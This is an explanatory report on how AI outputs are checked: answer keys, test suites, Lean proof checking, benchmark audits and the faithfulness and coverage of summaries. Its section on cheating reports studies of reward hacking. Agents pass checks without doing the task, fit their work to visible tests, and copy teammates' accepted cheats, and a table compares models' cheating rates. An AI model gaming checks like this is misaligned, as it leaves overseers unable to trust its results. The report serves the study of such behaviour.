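# Verifying AI Output With Clear Criteria and Without Them, From Proofs to Summaries of Long Documents

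## What it takes to check an AI output

Verification means deciding whether an output is correct or good enough, which is a separate job from producing it. AI outputs often come from a language model, a program that generates text after training on very large amounts of it. A person often does the checking, such as a programmer reviewing code that the model wrote or a manager reading a two-page summary of a long report. The person who decides whether to accept the output is called the evaluator.

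Some AI outputs are much harder to check than others. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, but checking a summary of a long report may require reading the whole report, which is the work the reader hoped to avoid.

An evaluator can waste work by rejecting a good output or let an error through by accepting a bad one. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as right. Suppose an evaluator sees 200 summaries, 40 of which contain a serious error, and accepts 10 of those 40 along with 150 of the sound ones. The false acceptance rate is 10 in 40, or 25%. Only one in 16 of the accepted summaries is wrong, but that figure is low largely because the model got most of the summaries right.

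### Criterion, evidence, competence and time

A check takes four things, and a shortage of any one can spoil it.

The criterion is the standard an output must meet to count as correct or good. Nobody disputes the criterion for a sum. The criterion for a wedding speech is looser, because guests can recognize a bad speech but few could write down the standard it fails to meet.

Evidence is what the evaluator must look at to apply the criterion. For a summary, the evidence is the source document or documents. A reader who has only the summary can notice that two paragraphs contradict each other, but cannot tell whether the source gave a figure as 4% or 40%.

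Evaluators can give different verdicts on an AI output because they lack evidence or because they lack a clear criterion, and the two causes can be hard to tell apart. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them. On some tasks, more context would settle the answer. For example, whether "the pharmacy" is open depends on which pharmacy is meant. On other tasks, people still disagree when they have all the context, so giving them more documents doesn't help. The paper proves that on these tasks, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate.

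Competence is the ability to apply the criterion to the evidence. A patient who has both a chest X-ray and the radiologist's report may be unable to tell whether they match. Time is the simplest need and often the scarcest. The two needs overlap somewhat, because a person with enough years could learn radiology, but most evaluators have only minutes or hours.

### Training a model on outputs that pass

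Developers use checks to train models as well as to screen their outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a checker gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Rewards come in two main kinds, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this sort of training, calls rule-based and model-based. A rule-based reward comes from an ordinary program that compares an answer with the known correct one or runs a set of tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the fields where this works: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database behind them, and games with a winner. Training in these fields aims to raise the average score, minus a penalty if the model drifts too far from its starting point.

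No rule-based program exists for checking qualities such as helpfulness, so developers collect human preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), rule-based rewards are less noisy than rewards based on human preferences, but they usually capture a narrower idea of quality, and the model may rarely earn one on hard problems.

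Reward can also come from an AI judge, a language model that grades a model's output. In the simplest version described in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), developers ask the judge for a yes or no on the whole answer. A more structured version breaks the request into a list of yes/no criteria that the judge checks separately, so an answer that meets four of six criteria earns partial credit. A written list like this, often with a weight for each criterion, is called a rubric.

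When any of these methods is used to reward a model during training, a wrong answer that passes the check earns the same reward as a right one. Training makes rewarded answers more common, so a weak check lets errors through and also trains the model to produce more of them.

### Five properties of an easily verified task

The link between checking and training led the AI researcher Jason Wei to propose a "verifier's law". In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five properties make a task easy to verify in this sense:

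- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes a few seconds;
- a checker can handle many solutions at the same time;
- the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions to the same problem from worse to better, beyond passing or failing them.

One of Wei's examples is the puzzle of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of unit size. A program can immediately confirm that the pieces fit without overlapping, and it can rank attempts by the size of the outer hexagon. Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* similarly says that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts, and get an automatic score for each.

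Of the four needs, Wei's list covers the criterion and time thoroughly but has no entry for evidence or competence, because on the tasks Wei has in mind somebody has already supplied both. Whoever wrote the answer key did the mathematics in advance, and whoever wrote the test suite worked out what the code should do. Wei describes this as doing some of the research up front. It can make a tedious check trivial, but it does not always do so. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps in checking answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may be missing from the list.

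The "law" is best taken as a rule of thumb. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But benchmarks that are hard to score seldom become popular, as Wei also says, so the record contains few tasks that could test the rule. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) argues that benchmarks of long software tasks also contain too few tasks that are hard to evaluate, and so may overstate what models can do on long projects.

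### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Models have also become good at some tasks that fail Wei's first test, such as writing, where people do not all agree on what is good. Jan Leike's November 2024 essay "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" provides a different vocabulary that helps here. It appeared in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, a newsletter about making AI systems act as people intend.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) treat Leike's distinction as a spectrum. At the crisp end, tasks such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. At the fuzzy end, it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree, for instance about what a research paper implies.

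A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Almost anyone can look and give the right answer, though hardly anyone could write a rule that separates buses from trams, vans and lorries in every photograph. The example also shows that the definition combines two separate things, since people agree about buses without being able to say why. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same group because human readers give a reliable enough signal for training, even without an exact standard.

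Bowkis and colleagues reserve "hard to supervise" for tasks on which human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. If evaluators made scattered mistakes, a panel of ten would do better than one person, because the mistakes would partly cancel. When everyone errs in the same direction, a bigger panel is more confident but no more accurate. As an example of experts agreeing on something false, Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to give it up.

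Checking real work tends to require both clear criteria and judgment. A test for bad behaviour in an AI system may run automatically and return a number, but someone still had to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

### Six outputs side by side

The four needs show why outputs that look similar can call for very different checks.

| Output | Criterion | Evidence | Competence | Time |
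|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solution | Each digit once in every row, column and box | The grid and its printed clues | Comparing digits | A minute or two |
| Code with tests | The tests pass | The code, the tests and a computer | Already built into the tests | Mostly machine time |
| Machine-checked proof | Every step follows by the rules of logic | The proof in a formal language | Understanding what the theorem states | Mostly machine time |
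| Summary of a short news story | Claims match the story, and the main points are there | The story | Ordinary reading | A few minutes |
| Summary of a book | The same, for the book | The whole book | Ordinary reading, for most books | Many hours |
| Summary of specialist medical literature | The same, for the studies | The papers | Medical and statistical training | Hours, even for an expert |

Code and proofs are relatively easy to check because a machine does the tedious part, but the machine's checks leave gaps. Tests often cover only necessary conditions for correctness, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a theorem follows, but a person has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one.

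Summaries of a book and of the medical literature are both hard to check, for different reasons. A 100,000-word novel takes about seven hours to read at 240 words a minute, but an evaluator who has read it can judge most of the summary without special training. Some claims take less reading to check. One passage can confirm that the heroine sells her house in Lisbon, while confirming that she never speaks to her brother again after a quarrel requires knowing everything that follows it. Checking for important omissions requires knowing the whole book.

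Extra reading time is of limited help to a layperson checking an AI summary of cancer trials. Suppose the summary says a drug extends patients' lives, but the trials measured how long tumours took to start growing again. A layperson could find the right table, see an impressive number and accept the claim. An oncologist would notice the error at once, because a delay in tumour growth does not always mean a longer life. How hard a task is to supervise can therefore depend on who supervises it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks like this, which are easy for experts to judge but hard for everyone else, to test methods that might help non-experts.

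Every summary also has to meet two standards, faithfulness and coverage, and only faithfulness has a fairly clear criterion. A summary is faithful if the source supports every claim in it. To check a claim, a reader finds the relevant passage and decides whether it supports the claim. Careful readers will often agree, though they may disagree about loose paraphrases. Coverage is the degree to which the summary includes what matters in the source, and what matters depends on who is asking. A hospital pharmacist and a health economist could want quite different summaries of the same trial.

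### Is checking easier than producing?

People who hope to hand large amounts of work to AI often rely on the idea that checking takes less effort than doing. Leike defended this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), under the heading "Evaluation is easier than generation". He argued that spectators who could never play professional football can tell who is winning, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working.

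Leike's most concrete case is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while four reviewers spend three hours each, or 12 in total, reviewing it. Even so, separate committees made the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree about 62% of the time. So the reviews are informative, but less so than the 77% makes them seem, and two committees can also agree to accept a paper that is wrong.

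Computer science has a more formal version of the argument. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

In Wei's examples, checking an output can take less time than producing it, about the same time, or more. A team needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether it works, though not whether it stores passwords safely. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

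Some alignment researchers reject the general principle that checking is easier than solving. They object that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument from NP shows only that, for those problems, checking is easier than solving. Outside NP, checking can be harder. Writing a computer program that eventually stops takes one line, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

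The usual reply is that people who delegate work can reject submissions that are too hard to check. Someone who asks for a program that stops, and receives one too tangled to follow, can ask for a plainer one. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high can ask for a bigger pile instead of measuring a doubtful one to the micron. If a flaw does slip past, a second reader who spots it can usually point it out in a way that others can confirm.

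Confirming that a particular line contains an error is much easier than confirming that no line does. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* builds on this difference. Where the requirements are hard to formalise, its method has a language model look for errors instead of certifying that an answer is correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that producing a correct answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because any one of them will do, while the checker may have to distinguish correct answers from nearly correct ones. Checking can still be easy when there are many correct answers. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but dividing by two shows whether a given number is odd.

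Models show a similar pattern on some tasks. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares it to recognising a name on a list that one could not recall unaided. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, researchers had three models check their own solutions step by step. Each model's verdicts consistently matched those of human annotators on a larger share of steps than the model had got right when solving the problems. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, because it would agree with the annotators only on the correct steps. The result therefore shows that the models checked better than blanket approval would, but it does not show what share of incorrect steps they accepted.

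The general principle that checking an output is easier than producing it helps less with summaries than it might seem to. Most of the work in summarising a long document is reading it, and a full check requires the same reading, so the evaluator saves little beyond the writing. The evaluator can reduce the work further only by accepting a partial check, for instance of a sample of the claims.

### Checks change as models improve

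The difficulty of checking a task can change as models improve. If every model's attempt to reproduce a published experiment is hopeless, grading the attempts against a list of requirements produces scores near zero. Those scores cannot guide training, so the task looks impossible to verify. Once some attempts get the data right but the analysis wrong, the same list can be used to tell better attempts from worse ones. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike suggests that in some areas of research people could write a rubric, train against it and keep revising it until it became hard to cheat.

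People can also make a check easier by timing it well. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes turning software engineers' everyday jobs into test tasks just after the engineers finish them. An engineer who has just spent a week on a problem can judge an AI's attempt at it with far less effort than a colleague who is new to the problem.

More capable systems also produce more complicated outputs, such as more elaborate experiments, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to become harder to evaluate. Leike, who is otherwise optimistic, wrote in January 2026 that his team at Anthropic had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. He also noted that many current methods for aligning models rely on people still being able to read and understand what the models produce.

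## Checking against answer keys, tests and proof checkers

Some checks don't require anyone to read the output. A program compares an answer with a stored one, runs code on sample inputs, or checks a proof step by step. Its verdict can be wrong if people made a mistake when writing the answer key, the tests or the statement of the theorem.

### Answer keys

An answer key is a list of questions with an accepted answer for each. The checking program extracts the final answer from the model's output and compares it with the key, ignoring the rest of the output. For a multiple-choice question, it only has to compare two letters. For other questions, it has to decide whether two answers that look different are equivalent. For example, 1/2, 0.5 and 50% are the same number, and sin 2x is the same function as 2 sin x cos x. The program will mark right answers wrong if its comparison is too strict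 and accept wrong answers if it is too loose.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. Each problem needed a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. The specialists often met these conditions by changing some parameters in a problem from one of their recent papers. The researchers then gave the problems to AI agents, models that can run programs and, in some tests, search the web as they work.

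Many of the answers were formulas, which physicists can write in many equivalent ways and with different symbols. Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead, because they decided that an AI judge translating each formula into a standard notation would add errors of its own. One of their problems concerns the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The answer to the original question is a formula. The graded version also gives the axions' speed, the refractive index of the solid and several other values, and its answer is the rate at two different axion masses. A wrong formula would rarely produce both correct numbers, so a match is good evidence that the agent found the right one.

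A match with a known answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than of a correct answer. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark that has models derive published physics results, notes that numerical agreement does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. For example, two sign errors can cancel and leave the right total. This matters to anyone who plans to reuse the derivation on another problem, though it may not matter if they need only the number.

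The key can also be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 physics problems right, but Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of its correct answers wrong. When they took the disputed answers back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. The corrected solutions matched Astra's answer in every case.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 20 of them. A model that answers 60% correctly will have about 412 answers marked wrong, of which 12 will be right. A model that answers 99% correctly will have about 30 marked wrong, of which 20 will be right. Since about two thirds of the stronger model's apparent errors are errors in the key, compared with about 3% of the weaker model's, it is worth rechecking the key when a strong model's answer is marked wrong.

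However, rechecking only the disagreements misses cases where the model and the specialist make the same mistake, because their answers match. Some of the physics specialists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, so shared mistakes are at least possible.

A question can also have more than one right answer without its author noticing. After the final runs, an automated analysis found two physics problems that did not fully specify their conventions. Two competent people can then get different numbers, for example, if only one of them includes a factor of 2π in a definition. Chandra and colleagues changed the key to allow the conventions the agents had used, and warned that other ambiguities might remain.

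### Tests and the faults they miss

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test of a program that sorts names might input "Cruz, Abe, Bell" and check that the output is "Abe, Bell, Cruz". A program that passes a collection of tests, called a test suite, gave the expected results on those inputs. It may still fail on other inputs, and the expected results themselves may be wrong.

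Tests can check other kinds of work too. In *UI-Mate* (2026), Tencent's Hy Frontier Team trained an agent to do office tasks on a computer by looking at the screen and using the applications. When the agent stops, a program inspects the final state of the computer and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the task was to fill in a spreadsheet, such a program could compare the cells with the right values. It would not detect that the agent had also moved an unrelated file unless the programmer had included a check for that.

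Random tests can easily miss a fault. Suppose an online shop's software charges the wrong amount whenever a customer combines a gift card with a discount code, as happens in 1% of orders. A tester who checks one random order has a 99% chance of missing the fault. With 100 random orders, the chance is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%, which is the false acceptance rate of this test among programs with a fault this common.

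If a fault affects a share p of inputs, n random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs affected | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5%, the tester needs about 300 random orders if the fault affects 1% of orders, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%. Even at the lower rate, a shop with 10,000 orders a day would get about ten wrong every day.

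Programmers usually choose their tests deliberately instead of at random. One test can catch the fault if the programmer thinks of combining a gift card with a discount code, but otherwise 1,000 tests can all miss it. To look for gaps, many teams measure test coverage, which is the share of the program's lines that at least one test runs. Even full test coverage leaves gaps. For example, a program might calculate a product's average rating in a single line, by dividing the sum of its ratings by the number of ratings. One test is enough to run that line, but the program will still fail on a product with no ratings.

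### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Most software projects also have a person check new code. In an open-source project, a contributor proposes a change, called a patch. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it into the main version.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares this kind of review with automatic tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, took its patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Automatic tests decide whether a model has solved each problem. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches from five AI models and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers were not told where each patch came from.

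The maintainers approved only about 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been approved once before. METR therefore scored models relative to that 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted maintainer scores were about 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

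Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other parts of the program, and a better test suite might have caught these. Others fixed the problem but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The tests applied a clear criterion, but it covered only part of what maintainers want from a patch. Their other criteria are less clear, which helps explain why they rejected nearly a third of the human patches.

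Fussy reviewers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being ready, and they rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% ready. When METR counted every patch at that level as a success, the models' results hardly changed. The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid patch. Maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

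The study has limits. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap could be quite different for the models of late 2026. METR found some sign that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but it mostly disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available when released.

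### Faulty tests

Tests can reject good code as well as accept bad code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

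The faults made the benchmark too hard in some places and too easy in others. Some tests required details the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Some instructions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Weak tests may be easier to overlook because they produce no failure to investigate.

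If 30% of the tasks are broken, then only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Its code for those tasks may have been fine, but the score alone can't show whether it was.

The tests came from real projects, where programmers had written them to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion. OpenAI argues that such tests can be too strict when used to judge any possible solution. It recommends that experienced developers write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. It also found that more capable models make these faults easier to find, since agents can now inspect every task in depth, which used to be too expensive.

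### Proof checkers

A proof checker can give a much stronger guarantee than a test suite, because a proof can cover every case instead of a sample. Lean, the best-known example, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can process. Each step of a proof must follow, by fixed rules, from definitions, earlier results or a few basic assumptions called axioms. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step fails.

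If the kernel accepts a proof and has no relevant bug, the statement follows from the axioms. But the statement may not mean what its author intended. For example, the kernel would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, but the theorem is worthless because there are no such numbers. This kind of mistake can be much harder to spot in a long statement full of technical definitions.

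In November 2026, Lean users had to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which encodes information about the prime numbers, and it states that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no conventional paper. The proof existed only as about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than five years to read without a break at ten seconds a line.

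Computers got through it within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the checks that the MIT mathematician ran with the help of Claude on the day of the release:

- All 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors.
- The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without this check, a proof could simply assume what it was supposed to prove.
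- The proof used exact copies of the official files of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, so nobody had altered its definitions.
- Lean's own kernel accepted every file, and two kernels that other people had written independently accepted the whole proof. One of them needed less than 28 minutes.
- The theorems matched a separate file containing the statements that the proof was supposed to establish.

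Running several kernels protects against a bug in any one of them, unless they all share it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that this approach worked well for years. But during 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people discovered a number of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. This checker was one of the two independent kernels that accepted the whole Riemann proof.

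By 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities had expressed full confidence in the proof, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026).

The computers could compare the theorem they had checked with a reference file, but a person had to read that file to confirm that it stated the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is twenty-odd lines long, far shorter than the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it and shows what would change if each clause were missing. The line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, and other people had already studied it closely. Three more lines, written for this release, extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

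Small details in those lines matter. Some of the related functions equal zero at points where the real part, one of the two coordinates of a complex number, is exactly 0. The hypothesis doesn't cover these points, so two of the lines exclude them by requiring a real part greater than 0. If they required "at least 0" instead, the statements would be false. A mathematician who knows the subject can spot the difference, but most people could not, so this part of the check still takes competence.

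A verified proof may also leave people without an explanation. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, but mathematicians who want to know why it is true need an argument they can follow. News Made Clear describes explaining the proof as a separate challenge.

### Cheating on clear criteria

The faults described so far have been accidental, but an AI agent can also look for a way to pass the check without doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this behaviour, known as reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. A clear criterion doesn't prevent it, because the agent can meet the criterion exactly as written and still not do the task.

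Measuring how often agents cheat is difficult. If a program could detect every cheat, the original check could use that program to reject them all. Researchers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, and both can be wrong. Efroni instead builds known loopholes into coding tasks, so a program can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of those loopholes, but an agent might still find one that nobody planted.

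The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes cheating rates for 20 models. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller list of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
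| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are fairly imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so models a few points apart may not differ. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Models from the same company also differ a lot, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating considerably without giving up automatic checks.

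Whether an agent cheats can also depend on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When they learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did.

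In one experiment, 34% of the agents who saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat still cheated. The habit also carried over to new tasks. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen only an empty record. These rates are much higher than the best ones in Gray Swan's table, but the two studies don't contradict each other because they used different tasks and instructions.

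Cheating also undermines the arithmetic about test coverage. The 37% figure assumes that the tests are a random sample and that the program was written without knowledge of them. An agent that can see the tests can fit its work to them, and then a thousand passes may be almost no evidence about the remaining inputs. Hiding some tests from the agent helps restore the second assumption, as long as they stay hidden.

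### Work that benchmarks leave out

Benchmark builders have good reasons to choose tasks with answer keys, tests or proofs, but this makes benchmarks a skewed sample of real work. Tasks with unclear goals, or with results that take a lot of effort to check, are less likely to be included because somebody would have to grade every model's attempt.

Training probably makes the skew worse. If the verifier's law holds, the kinds of task that fill benchmarks are also the easiest to train models on, so high scores are even weaker evidence of how well a model can do the rest of a job.

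The selection is easy to see in recent benchmarks. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) contains 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, which its creators chose because proposed solutions can be checked comparatively clearly. Chandra and colleagues found that some fields, such as quantum field theory, offer plenty of hard calculations with verifiable answers, while others offer fewer. They also point out that physicists reach such calculations only late in a project, after choosing a theory and a question to ask about it. In the team's experience, agents still choose uninteresting problems and are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, but the team has not measured either weakness.

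Training data can be skewed in a similar way. *UI-Mate* reports that collections of computer tasks end up containing mostly short jobs in a single application, because these are easy to set up. Long jobs that move information between several applications remain rare, although much office work consists of them.

Nobody knows how large the effect is, because the missing tasks have no scores. METR's comparison gives a rough idea for one kind of work: the same patches scored about 24 points lower when maintainers judged them than when automatic tests did. But even those tasks were suitable for automatic tests. For other kinds of work, the evidence is mostly people's impression that models do worse on work graded by hand.

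Benchmarks could include some harder-to-grade tasks if people were willing to pay for the grading. Suppose a task takes an engineer 40 hours, and grading an attempt takes 5% of that, or two hours. Grading 20 attempts takes as long as doing the task once, which may be acceptable for an important benchmark. The First Proof challenge in mathematics already uses human experts to assess proofs. Another option is to give agents a very large task with a clear final goal, such as an ambitious research result. To succeed, an agent would have to set priorities and manage its resources well, even though nobody graded those skills separately. Such tasks are expensive to run, and a failure may not reveal which skill the agent lacked.

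Tasks like summarising a long report are hard to include in benchmarks. Two good summaries of the same report may have almost no sentences in common, so an answer key with only one accepted answer is of little use.

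## What makes a summary correct, and how often AI summaries are

Without an answer key, a checker has to compare a summary with its source. Besides faithfulness and coverage, a correct summary must also keep the source's emphasis and qualifications, so that readers get roughly the same impression as they would from the source itself.

### Faithfulness, coverage and emphasis

Suppose a town makes its buses free for six months and then publishes a 60-page report. Passengers made 12% more trips than in the same months of the previous year, and students made most of the extra trips. Petrol prices also rose, so the town can't tell how much of the increase came from the free fares. A table on page 41 shows that the trial went £300,000 over budget.

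If a summary wrongly gives the increase as 21%, anyone with the report can find the right passage and spot the mistake in a minute. If the summary leaves out the overspend, it contains no sentence to check, so only someone who has read page 41 or thinks to search for the cost will notice. Checking coverage is harder than checking faithfulness because the reader has to start from the source, which may be very long, instead of from the short summary.

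A summary can mention everything important and still mislead. If it spends five sentences on the extra trips and half a sentence on the overspend, it makes the trial look more successful than the report does. It might also drop a qualification, the words that limit a claim. For example, "Free fares increased trips by 12%" leaves out the authors' doubts about the cause. Strictly, this is a faithfulness error, because the report doesn't support the unqualified claim, but it is easy to miss because the number is right and the passage about trips seems to confirm it.

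A summary that scores well on faithfulness may score badly on completeness. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, studied an app made by their own company, Careology. Patients record their symptoms, medication and mood in the app, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarises the records for clinicians. An AI judge scored the summaries from 0 to 1, and the averages were 0.94 for faithfulness and 0.86 for completeness. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.26, so one is a weak predictor of the other.

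The completeness scores were unreliable. When the researchers read the summaries with low scores, they found that the judge had marked most of them down for not repeating the patient's name after the first sentence. Hospital staff also reviewed summaries, and some complained about medication doses, but the model had never received the medication information they expected to see. To judge coverage fairly, a checker needs to know exactly which documents the model had.

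Where a fact appears in the source can affect whether the summary includes it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how similar summaries were to different parts of their sources. Average similarity ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, depending on the model and the type of text, and from 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. The difference is small, but a checker who reads only the opening pages will tend to slightly overestimate how well the summary covers the whole source.

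### Checking claim by claim

To check faithfulness carefully, a person or program splits the summary into claims, finds the evidence for each, labels each claim, and combines the labels into a verdict.

"Free fares increased trips by 12%, mostly among students" contains three claims: trips rose by 12%, free fares caused the rise, and students made most of the extra trips. The bus report supports the first and third claims, but not the second. A single label for the whole sentence would not show which claims the report supports.

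Splitting a summary into claims can also hide an error. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an association of public broadcasters), gives an example from AI answers to news questions. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation "following" a man's exoneration. Both events happened, but according to the BBC article that ChatGPT cited, the new investigation began while the man's appeal was still under way. A checker who confirms each event separately will miss the mistake, so the order of events has to count as a claim too.

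In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) present VeriGray, a collection of 2,044 labelled sentences from 412 AI summaries of news reports and similar texts. They say that finding the evidence is the slowest part of checking a summary. A checker may need only one passage to confirm a supported claim, but has to search the whole source before concluding that nothing supports an invented one.

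Many checkers use only two labels, supported and unsupported. Ding and colleagues use more, because annotators often disagree about cases in between. They also set aside sentences that state no fact, such as an offer to provide more information.

| Label | Meaning | Example from VeriGray |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | The source states the same thing | The date on which a jet was shot down |
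| Implicitly supported | The claim follows from the source, which never states it directly | An event was "not the first" of its kind, because the source mentions an earlier one |
| Contradicting | The source implies the opposite | A boxing-style title defence credited to the challenger instead of the champion |
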